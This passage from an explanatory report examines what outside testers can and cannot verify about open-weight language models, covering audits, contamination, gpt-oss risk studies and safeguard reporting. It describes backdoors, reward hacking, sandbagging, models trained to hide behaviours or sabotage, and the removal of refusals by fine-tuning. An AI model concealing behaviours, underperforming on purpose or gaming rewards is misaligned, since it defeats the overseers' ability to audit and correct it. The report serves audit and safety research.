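Developers have begun to set rules for the testers they admit. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. But developers can also limit testers by controlling what they see. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers complain that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but that the programme announced in November offered much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said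 that only two of the four participating organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

One of the four, Apollo Research, has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee not on an approved list. The assessors can publish their findings only after OpenAI has removed confidential information. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

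Testers of a downloaded model face none of these conditions, and a critic who distrusts CAISI can run the same weights. The tester determines how much of the work a critic can repeat. CTF-Archive is public, so anyone with enough hardware can run V4 Pro on all 285 puzzles and replace CAISI's estimate with a measured score. They cannot run it on PortBench until CAISI releases that benchmark.

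## What do the weights fail to show about training?

When two testers run the same weights and get the same result, readers can be fairly confident about what the model does, but they still can't tell how it came to do it. Someone with the weights of GLM-5.3 can measure how well it writes exploits, but can't tell whether Z.ai trained it on exploits, rewarded it for writing them, or was surprised that it could.

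### Why the history is missing

During training, a program makes a small change to the weights after each batch of examples. The finished file holds only the total of these changes. It does not list the examples or record which ones produced a particular behaviour. Different training sets can also lead to much the same behaviour.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to show 14 unwelcome behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, so that they could test methods of investigation on models with known faults. They taught each behaviour in two ways. One method used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 documents that only described the behaviour, written as reports of fictional tests. Both methods produced all 14 behaviours, so a tester who caught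 one of these models flattering people could not tell from the flattery alone which kind of data was responsible.

Testers also try only a sample of the possible inputs. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of requests, the chance that n random requests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Anthropic expected its hidden restriction on Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A tester who sent 1,000 random requests would have had a 74% chance of missing it, and one who sent 10,000 a 5% chance. A developer can make a behaviour much rarer than that by tying it to a phrase that nobody would type by accident. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases.

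### Questions that open weights settle

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026), Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues consider which research questions scientists can answer with a closed model and which with an open-weight one. Their answers apply equally to safety testers.

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
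| Show that some model can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the filters and tools around it | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from inputs and outputs | Only if the provider also supplies missing information, such as the probabilities of different answers | Yes |
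| Explain behaviour from the model's internals | No | Sometimes; researchers may also need the training data or code |

Open weights make a large difference in the middle rows. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, in which scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Researchers can keep a downloaded model and test the same version again.

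Researchers often need the training data, or copies of the model saved during training, to find out how the data shaped the model. They can draw firmer conclusions from several versions trained from different random starting points, because a feature that appears in only one version may be due to chance. An open-weight release usually gives them one finished model from one training run. A few developers, including those of Pythia and OLMo, also publish the data, the training code and copies saved during training.

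### Access to a model and access to documents about it

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) draws a related distinction for auditors between white-box access to a model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built and deployed the model, including its training data, code, methods and internal test results.

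An auditor who has only a model's internals can't evaluate the training data or the developer's methods, and needs the developer's documents for that. The internals do let the auditor run tests, which the documents alone don't allow, and can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor may worry that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. If no program can work out those politics from the model's internal signals, the model probably doesn't tailor its answers to them.

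Documents also help auditors choose their tests. If the developer hired an unrepresentative group of people to rate the model's answers, auditors can look for biases the group may have passed on. If the developer's internal tests covered one danger thoroughly, auditors can focus on another. Documented fine-tuning settings can also save outsiders a lot of work, since the developer may have spent weeks or months finding them.

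In this scheme, a model card provides limited outside-the-box access. Casper and colleagues consider it less informative than full documentation of training and testing, but for an open-weight model it may be the only outside-the-box information that outsiders get.

### Data sources and hazardous material

Researchers have found hateful material and child sexual abuse material in widely used training datasets by examining the datasets themselves. With only the weights, they can use the right prompts to make a model reproduce training data it has memorised, but this recovers only fragments.

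One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An AI agent that investigated the model through ordinary conversation rarely discovered this. The researchers then gave the agent a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

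Fragments like these can show that the training data contained particular material, but they can't show that something was left out. They also don't show how much of the material there was or whether the developer had permission to use it. Outsiders can learn even less about the people who labelled the data, and Reuel and colleagues found no outside results on that subject.

Developers sometimes remove hazardous material, such as detailed virology, from the data before training. An outsider can test whether the model knows the subject, but a poor result could mean that the developer filtered the material out, that the data never contained much of it, or that the model learned it and was later trained not to show it.

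Fine-tuning can help show whether a model lacks harmful knowledge or has only been trained to suppress it. Suppressed abilities can return after further training on a small number of examples, while knowledge the model never acquired should take longer to teach. In their 2026 paper on open-weight safeguards, Casper and colleagues report that removing whole fields of science or engineering seems to produce more durable gaps, while removing toxic language or narrow topics does not. Quick recovery therefore suggests that the model already had the knowledge. Slow recovery suggests that the knowledge was missing, but does not show whether the developer removed it on purpose.

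The gpt-oss models, whose training data OpenAI filtered for hazardous material, show why outsiders need both the weights and the developer's account. According to Casper and colleagues, later work found that one filtering method was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, although other researchers had greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks by filtering. Model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing the filter used, which makes it hard to work out why the results differ. Those details can matter, since one multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training but also removed many harmless documents.

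### Test questions that leaked into training

Public test questions circulate on the internet, so a developer can train on them by accident. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 questions and can solve half of the rest. It scores 30 + 35 = 65, although it solves only 50% of unfamiliar questions. An outsider who downloads the weights and repeats the test will get the same inflated score.

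Michaelov and colleagues warn that, even with open weights, unknown overlap between training and test data can seriously distort conclusions. Their "yes" for measuring behaviour is therefore correct in a limited sense. Researchers with the weights can measure a model's score on a test, but they can't always tell how well it would do on similar questions it has never seen.

Outsiders have some ways to check whether test questions leaked into the training data. They can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops, or compare scores on private and public tests. A drop is evidence of leakage, though the new questions may be harder. A failure to recite the old questions is weaker evidence that there was no leakage, since seeing an answer in training can raise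 a model's score even if the model can't repeat that answer exactly.

The developer can search its training data for questions from any public test, but outsiders can't because they don't have the data. The developer doesn't have the questions from a private test unless testers have sent them to its hosted service. Michaelov and colleagues note that developers may train on what users type, which can include test questions. Testers who run a downloaded model on their own machines avoid sharing their questions with the developer.

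### Rewards and misbehaviour during training

After a model has learned from text, developers usually have it practise tasks while a program or another model scores its attempts. Further training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Sometimes a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might recognise the test and print the expected answer.

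Successful cheating raises the score, so a developer who watches only the score will mistake cheating for progress. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, therefore advises developers to save every attempt in full and examine how the model earned its reward, but outsiders don't get those records.

*Occamy-1.0* (2026), the technical report on an open model for office work with 35 billion weights, describes training problems that only the developers' records could reveal. Some of the automatically generated practice tasks required abilities the model did not have. One kind asked it to interpret images without a working tool for doing so, and the model could be rewarded for making up a plausible answer. The developers also found that choosing training examples by their scores could promote cheating, since successful cheats score well. They concluded that most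 of the reward hacking they saw came from defects in the tasks and the scoring, not from strategic deception. Someone testing the finished model might find that it sometimes makes up answers about images, but could not discover the broken tasks.

Outsiders can look for habits that a bad reward taught a model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) warns that any judgement made later from a model's records has an error rate. A more reliable approach is to build a task with a deliberate loophole and have a program detect whether the model uses it. Anyone with the weights can run this test, but it will show only whether the model cheats, not which reward taught it to or whether the developer knew.

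The developer may also have seen bad behaviour and trained the model to stop. If the finished model behaves well in tests, the training may have removed the behaviour or only taught the model to hide it. Sheshadri and colleagues taught their models the 14 behaviours, then trained the models not to admit to them. The models confessed far less often but kept the behaviours. A tester who knew that an earlier version had misbehaved would look harder for signs that the behaviour remained.

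OpenAI disclosed that it had put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss's chain of thought, which matters for the same reason. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out while acting as before. A tester who reads an innocent chain of thought can't easily tell whether the model was trained this way.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

The hardest case for outside testers is a developer that deliberately hides a behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving or rejecting loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the amount.

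They prove two main results. The first applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can verify. The backdoored model gives a different answer from the original only when the input contains a valid signature. Someone who can run inputs through both models, but cannot look inside either, has no feasible way to find an input on which they differ.

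The second result, unlike the first, covers testers who have the weights. It applies to two simple kinds of model: those built on random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The cheating developer uses the standard training method and unaltered data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Even a tester who has the complete model and all the training data can't efficiently tell the tampered model from a clean one.

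The proof for the first kind of model assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve in the worst case. The proof for the second assumes that a "planted clique", a group of points all connected to one another, is hard to find when hidden in a large random network. Cryptographers widely believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

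If the assumptions hold, Goldwasser and colleagues' result shows that no efficient method can find every backdoor in every kind of model. It doesn't show that a backdoor in an open-weight language model would be undetectable, because neither kind of model they studied is a modern language model, and they leave open whether the method extends to other forms of training. An accurate list of the training data would not help in the cases they studied either, because the data was clean.

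The most studied backdoors in language models come from poisoned training examples and are easier to defend against. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who relies only on the labels of poisoned examples can't get cryptographic protection. If training on a sample S of labelled examples is enough to teach a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with an equally large sample can run the same training. This gives the defender a detector, h(x) = B(Train(S), x), where B checks whether the newly trained model's backdoor responds to the input x.

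Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was simple enough for the attacker to install, the defender could reconstruct it from a similar number of examples. Backdoors with cryptographically hard rules did not work for the attacker either. But the defender needs examples of triggers, which the weights do not automatically provide. These examples may come from earlier testing or from an investigation after someone has used the backdoor. An attacker can also avoid Kaneko's limit by writing the backdoor directly into the weights.

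### Searching for hidden behaviour

Several research groups published better methods of searching for backdoors in 2026. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to look for a trigger phrase in a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the token that the method ranked first out of the whole vocabulary was part of the trigger phrase. The two models in the test each had fewer than 400 million weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Training a model to evade the method could push the trigger out of first place overall, although it still ranked first in at least one part of each model.

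In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model they assume is clean. They train it to imitate the suspect model's internal signals on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't trigger the hidden behaviour, so the clean model learns to copy only the suspect's normal behaviour. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for prompts where the internal signals still differ.

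In one test, researchers trained a model to answer obsessive messages about Harry Potter with a quotation from the villain Voldemort. The search ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked. Its ranking scored 0.78, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order averages 0.18. Across eight backdoored models, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85.

The method needs a clean model for comparison and some prompts that resemble the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of such prompts by hand, though they argue that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain similar ones. The method scored lowest on a model whose trigger was a single artificial code word, which few ordinary prompts resemble. An investigator who found nothing suspicious could not be sure that the collection included any prompts like the trigger.

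Other methods need the weights from before fine-tuning, or a large set of models already labelled as clean or poisoned. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a method that worked well on standard tests but required both. A developer could help outsiders by publishing earlier versions of a model along with the final one.

### Auditing experiments

Researchers test auditors by giving them a model in which someone else has planted a secret. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring used during its training and to conceal this objective. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong. The three teams that had both the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model through an API, did not. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute.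 But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho cite this contrast as evidence that access matters.

The experiment supports deep access in general, but it is weaker evidence for public weights. People who download a typical open-weight model get the weights without the training data, and no team in the experiment was in that position. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) suggests that the data mattered. Anthropic built an AI agent to play the same game, and it found the objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when many agents pooled their findings. Tools for studying the model's internals and tools for searching its training data were both key to winning, but outsiders can use only the first kind on most open-weight models.

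*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to an outsider's situation. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than the model can. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team received the models without being told how the red team had trained them. After 160 hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that did not sandbag.

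The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and raised its score to two out of five. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, so people with the weights can often undo sandbagging. But this training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that with one blue team and so few models, they can't estimate how often auditors would fail.

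*AuditBench* covers more models and many more attempts. Its investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and it had ten guesses at each hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best tool, which had a second AI model write varied openings for the tested model to continue. Tools that examined the models' internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompt-based tools, though a stronger investigator might use them better.

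The training method strongly affected how often the agent succeeded. Averaged across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents describing its behaviour, and in 22.2% on the hardest type, which had learned from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. An outsider who finds nothing wrong with a model usually doesn't know which type the model more closely resembles, so can't tell how reassuring the result is.

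Goyal and colleagues also found that deeper access has limits. They trained programs to detect lies by four language models and gave the programs increasing access to the models' internals. The first layer of internal signals helped a great deal, but further layers did not always help with kinds of lies that the programs had not seen in training.

Developers can do better when they know where to look. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two that were not. A researcher working with an automated agent identified all five correctly within two hours. Working alone, the agent flagged one of the three saboteurs and missed the other two, because it overlooked the incriminating conversations among about 2,100 others.

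This was a fairly easy case, since the sabotaging models had not learned to hide their behavior. They misbehaved mainly on Anthropic's internal work, and Treutlein and colleagues say that such models should be hard to tell from harmless ones without data from the relevant setting. Anthropic had that data, and the auditor knew what kind of sabotage to look for. An outside tester might lack both the data and that knowledge.

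### What outsiders can check

A developer can omit embarrassing facts from its report or misstate them, so a sceptic may prefer tests of the model to the developer's claims about its training. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that questioning a model provides concrete evidence about that particular system. The developer of a closed model could secretly answer an auditor's question with the model's response to a different one, and in simulated audits, Goyal and colleagues found that access to internals was decisive for catching this. Public weights make the evidence stronger because anyone who runs them independently avoids this risk.

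But outsiders can check some kinds of statement much better than others.

| Developer's statement | What outsiders can do with the weights | What they can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a particular size and design | Inspect the files | Why the developer chose them |
| The model scored 65% on a public test | Repeat the test | Whether it trained on the questions |
| The training data ends in a particular month | Ask about later events | The exact date |
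| We removed material on dangerous viruses | Test the model's knowledge before and after fine-tuning | What the developer removed, and how |
| We kept test questions out of the training data | Look for memorised questions | That no undetected overlap remains |
| We did not penalise the model's written reasoning | Look for reasoning that doesn't match its actions | How the developer rewarded it |
| We saw no serious cheating during training | Test the finished model for cheating | What happened in training |

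For most of these statements, outsiders can more easily find evidence that the developer is wrong than prove it right. If a model recites a test question word for word, that casts serious doubt on the developer's claim to have kept the question out of the training data, but if it doesn't recite the question, the claim could still be true or false.

A developer's statement has some value even if nobody can check it from the weights, because the developer can be held responsible if a former employee, a court or an auditor with access to the training records later shows that it was false. Casper and colleagues argue that closer scrutiny of a developer's decisions can also deter it from taking risks.

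In principle, a developer could prove some claims about training without asking anyone to trust it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss methods for proving to a sceptic that the developer followed an agreed training procedure. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and the sceptic also needs assurance that the random numbers were fair. The approach suits a standard procedure agreed in advance, but developers of leading models devise much of their training themselves. For now, they could more easily let an auditor examine the training records in confidence.

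## What can only the developer say about safeguards and the decision to release?

A tester can find out that a model writes working exploits on request, but not whether its developer intended this. To judge the model's safeguards and the decision to release it, outsiders need to know what the developer wanted the safeguards to stop and what test result would have prevented the release.

### Intended and observed behaviour

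Some developers publish descriptions of how they intend their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), outsiders can use the document to judge whether a model's behavior is "a bug or a feature". Anthropic gives much the same reason for publishing the "constitution" it uses to train its Claude models.

Neither document proves how a model behaves, so testers have to measure it. OpenAI's Spec usually describes the behaviour the company wants its models to show within about three months, so a mismatch may only mean that training has not caught up. Anthropic warns of a gap between its intentions and reality. A stated policy still lets testers say whether a result is a fault.

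If a model turns known software flaws into working exploits for anyone who asks, it helps both defenders, who write exploits to prove that a flaw needs fixing, and criminals, who write them to break in. OpenAI deliberately allows some of this work. Its *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* says that vetted defenders meet fewer refusals when they look for vulnerabilities or analyse malware, but that the company still blocks credential theft and attacks on other people's systems.

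In August 2026 OpenAI set up two tiers of access for defenders under the name Daybreak, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. The Blue tier offers GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level hacking safeguards, and the Red tier offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate model for advanced work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits and bypassing logins, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. OpenAI published the 95% as an improvement, but a tester who did not know what GPT-5.6-Cyber was for might conclude that its safeguards had failed.

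Similar behaviour in GLM-5.3 is harder to interpret. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 430 tasks based on software vulnerabilities. For each task, they asked the model to explain a flaw, write a proof of concept that demonstrates it, and write an exploit. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 1,290 requests, much as GLM-5.2 had refused none of CAISI's exploit-writing tasks. Z.ai had said that it trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks. The training may have failed, or Z.ai may not consider an exploit request malicious unless the user states a criminal purpose. Z.ai's model card contains no safeguard results that would help a reader choose between these explanations.

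Saebo and colleagues had to draw their own line between safe and risky requests. Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring an attacker to a usable weapon, and the researchers treated ratings of 1 and 2 as safe. Pairs of experts gave the same rating 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky 82.4% of the time. Since experts disagree this often about which requests are too risky, outsiders can't assume that a developer drew the line where they would.

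Some results look like faults even when the developer hasn't stated its policy. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 service refused 93.0% of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 75.8% of the higher-risk ones, and it is hard to imagine a company wanting that. Other results are ambiguous. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests when Saebo and colleagues added an explanation, such as a lab assignment or a penetration test for a client. OpenAI might want the model to accept such explanations, or the model might be easy to fool.

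OpenAI can verify a defender's identity before granting access, but the developer of an open-weight model can't check who is using a downloaded copy. If that developer trains the model to help defenders write exploits, the model will help attackers too. Only the developer can say whether it accepted that risk or tried to prevent it.

### The weights and the hosted service

Outside tests of a hosted model measure the model and the system around it together. Across the seven closed models in Saebo and colleagues' study, 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals (99.5%) happened because the provider's filter stopped the request or the provider switched to another model. The other 28 were explicit refusals by the models themselves.

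The study can't show that these models would help almost anyone if their weights were public, because a filter that acts first hides how they would have responded. OpenAI's figures suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol's trained-in refusals are strong. In the Blue tier, without the system-level safeguards, the model completed only 2.0% of the advanced hacking requests, compared with 1.5% on the ordinary service. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* also reports that the model can refuse sensitive requests, such as testing attacks on live systems, without those safeguards. OpenAI could compare the two rates because it could switch off the system-level safeguards.

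In biology, model-level and system-level safeguards may work better together than either does alone. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. SecureBio notes that the best models on this test refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts by combining the two kinds of safeguards. If a developer published the weights of one of those models, people who downloaded it would get only the model-level safeguards.

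Testing an open-weight model through a hosted service can also give a misleading picture of its safety. Saebo and colleagues recorded ten refusals from the open-weight MiMo V2.6 Pro, but all ten came from the hosting company's filter, which someone running the same weights at home would not have. A test of the bare weights, on the other hand, may exaggerate the danger of a well-guarded service. Z.ai said it had added screening and monitoring for GLM-5.3, so a reader of any safety result for that model needs to know whether those systems were on.

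### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should test two versions of a model and publish both sets of results. Testing a version that refuses nothing shows what the model can do, and testing the finished version shows how well the safeguards work. Together, the results affect which kind of release is reasonable.

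| Dangerous abilities before safeguards | Refusals after safeguards | Hosted service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | Strong | Probably safe | Probably safe |
| None found | Weak | May be safe | May be safe |
| Found | Strong | May be safe with restrictions | Unsafe |
| Found | Weak | Unsafe until safeguards improve | Unsafe |

Someone who sees only a high refusal rate can't tell the first row from the third. The difference may be manageable for a hosted model, because the provider controls access, but it determines whether an open-weight release is safe, because people can remove the refusals.

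Refusal rates are still useful to companies that run the weights unchanged. Bowen and colleagues add that a developer learns whether its refusal training works before building a model dangerous enough to need that training.

They tested the scheme on four closed models, using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They then rewrote some of the questions as openly dangerous requests and kept 39.

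| Model | Accuracy | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

With only 39 requests, a rate of 10–15% is about four to six answers, so small differences between models mean little. Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration. If the highest accuracy a developer could accept were 60%, o1 and GPT-4o would be too dangerous to release as open weights, but all four models would pass if the limit were 80%. Readers can't judge from the scores alone whether a release was acceptable.

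One objection to double reporting is that a developer needs only one convincing argument that a model is safe, so if the model can't do anything dangerous, its refusal rate doesn't matter. Bowen and colleagues reply that test results should also help governments and researchers plan for later models. Another objection is that a version without refusals is dangerous to create and store. Bowen and colleagues answer that developers can restrict access to it. Their proposal mainly concerns misuse, and they acknowledge that it does less to reveal a model that deceives its developer.

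Once the weights are public, outsiders can remove a model's refusals and test it themselves. Bowen and colleagues trained Llama 3 models to stop refusing, and the models kept their accuracy on the study's chemistry questions. But removing refusals does not show what a model could do after training in a dangerous subject. Developers also need to say exactly which version they tested. Meta described some of its hacking tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests.

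### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Developers of open-weight models rarely publish such tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialised data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a similar model from scratch.

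The team trained a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a task. The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of general ability.

For biology, OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to search the web and answer specialist questions. Some of the training data was public, but OpenAI also had private data, including questions on tacit knowledge (unwritten practical know-how) prepared with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and the browsing data behind its Deep Research product. Early tests showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team used o3, a closed OpenAI model, to put errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

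For hacking, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find hidden text. The model could use a terminal with standard security tools and search the web, but OpenAI blocked sites that contained the solutions.

Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, they used four main tests and also compared the result with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

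| Test | Expert score | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 and about level with the open models |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for a strong individual | Between the two expert scores and about level with o3 and Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: correcting errors in published procedures | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
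| TroubleshootingBench: correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below the experts and o3, above the open models |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer. A tester who did not remove the refusals would have learned nothing about the model's ability from that score.

The hacking training achieved little. The original model had never refused a hacking task, so there were no refusals to remove. The model rarely searched the web, and searching seldom helped. On professional-level challenges the trained model scored about three points below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. Wallace and colleagues blamed general weaknesses, such as misjudging how long commands would take and giving up on good ideas too soon.

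"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but did not substantially advance it. The researchers acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They trained gpt-oss for malicious use but did not do the same with the other open models, so they underestimated those models too. An equal comparison would probably have shown gpt-oss adding less to existing capabilities.

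The comparison also changed while OpenAI was preparing the release. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio tested both and found that the maliciously trained gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out, and OpenAI found in its own tests that they were competitive with gpt-oss, but SecureBio had finished its work by then. The claim that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models in biology therefore depended partly on tests that only OpenAI had run.

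Wallace and colleagues say their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They also say OpenAI makes the final judgement on risk through a "holistic process" covering test results, possible attackers and available safeguards. An outsider could question any score in the study, but could not tell from the scores how much weight OpenAI gave each one.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and records of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned version of a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI also held a one-hour question session for the reviewers. The public weights contain none of this material.

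METR's review was narrow. OpenAI asked for recommendations on bringing out dangerous abilities and on further tests, but only ones that concerned catastrophic risks and that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology company that heavily retrained the model for legitimate reasons and then published the result.

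METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine. In its table, METR lists eight as implemented, and it describes one more as partly addressed. The review improved the study in ways that readers can check. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' performance, reran all the models on it, and added the training data on faulty laboratory procedures.

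OpenAI also published its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations from the whole group of reviewers. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because the test reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests did not. Outsiders can dispute that reason, but they could not have discovered it by testing the model.

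METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for rating a model "High". It asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI answered by describing its holistic process. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits it had set before the tests. OpenAI did not show METR the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for setting them.

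METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its text. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the published paper with an earlier draft when discussing OpenAI's response on thresholds, and OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. METR disclosed the removal, so readers know that the part of the review on release criteria is incomplete.

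### What outsiders could repeat

When OpenAI published the weights, outsiders could repeat some of this work but not all of it.

| Part of the study | Could outsiders repeat it? |
|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Yes, with ordinary fine-tuning |
| Hacking training and tests | Largely; many of the challenges are public, but OpenAI's simulated networks are its own |
| Biology training | Only with substitutes for OpenAI's private data and training software |
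| Biology tests | Partly; some questions are private |
| Comparison with open models | Yes, and they could also give those models malicious training |
| Comparison with o3 | Partly; for biology OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals |
| Effect of filtering the biology data | No; OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of its closed o4-mini |
| Weighing the results for release | No |

The costs also differ greatly. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites earlier research that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. The attacker in OpenAI's study could spend at least 5,000 times as much. A university group can therefore afford to find out what gpt-oss does without refusals, but probably can't afford to match the full biology training. OpenAI, for good reason, did not publish its maliciously trained models, so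 outsiders can't test them directly.

Later research has examined parts of the question, including the work that found one filtering method ineffective on gpt-oss. Outsiders have also done worst-case studies of other models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes tests of Evo 2, an open-weight model of biological sequences whose developers had left hazardous material out of the training data. Fine-tuning could restore some of the missing abilities, and Evo 2's internal signals contained some of the relevant information even without it.

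That study shows that outsiders can thoroughly test a developer's claim about a safeguard when they have the weights and know what the safeguard was. Its findings don't apply to gpt-oss, which is a different kind of model.

### Why the threshold has to come first

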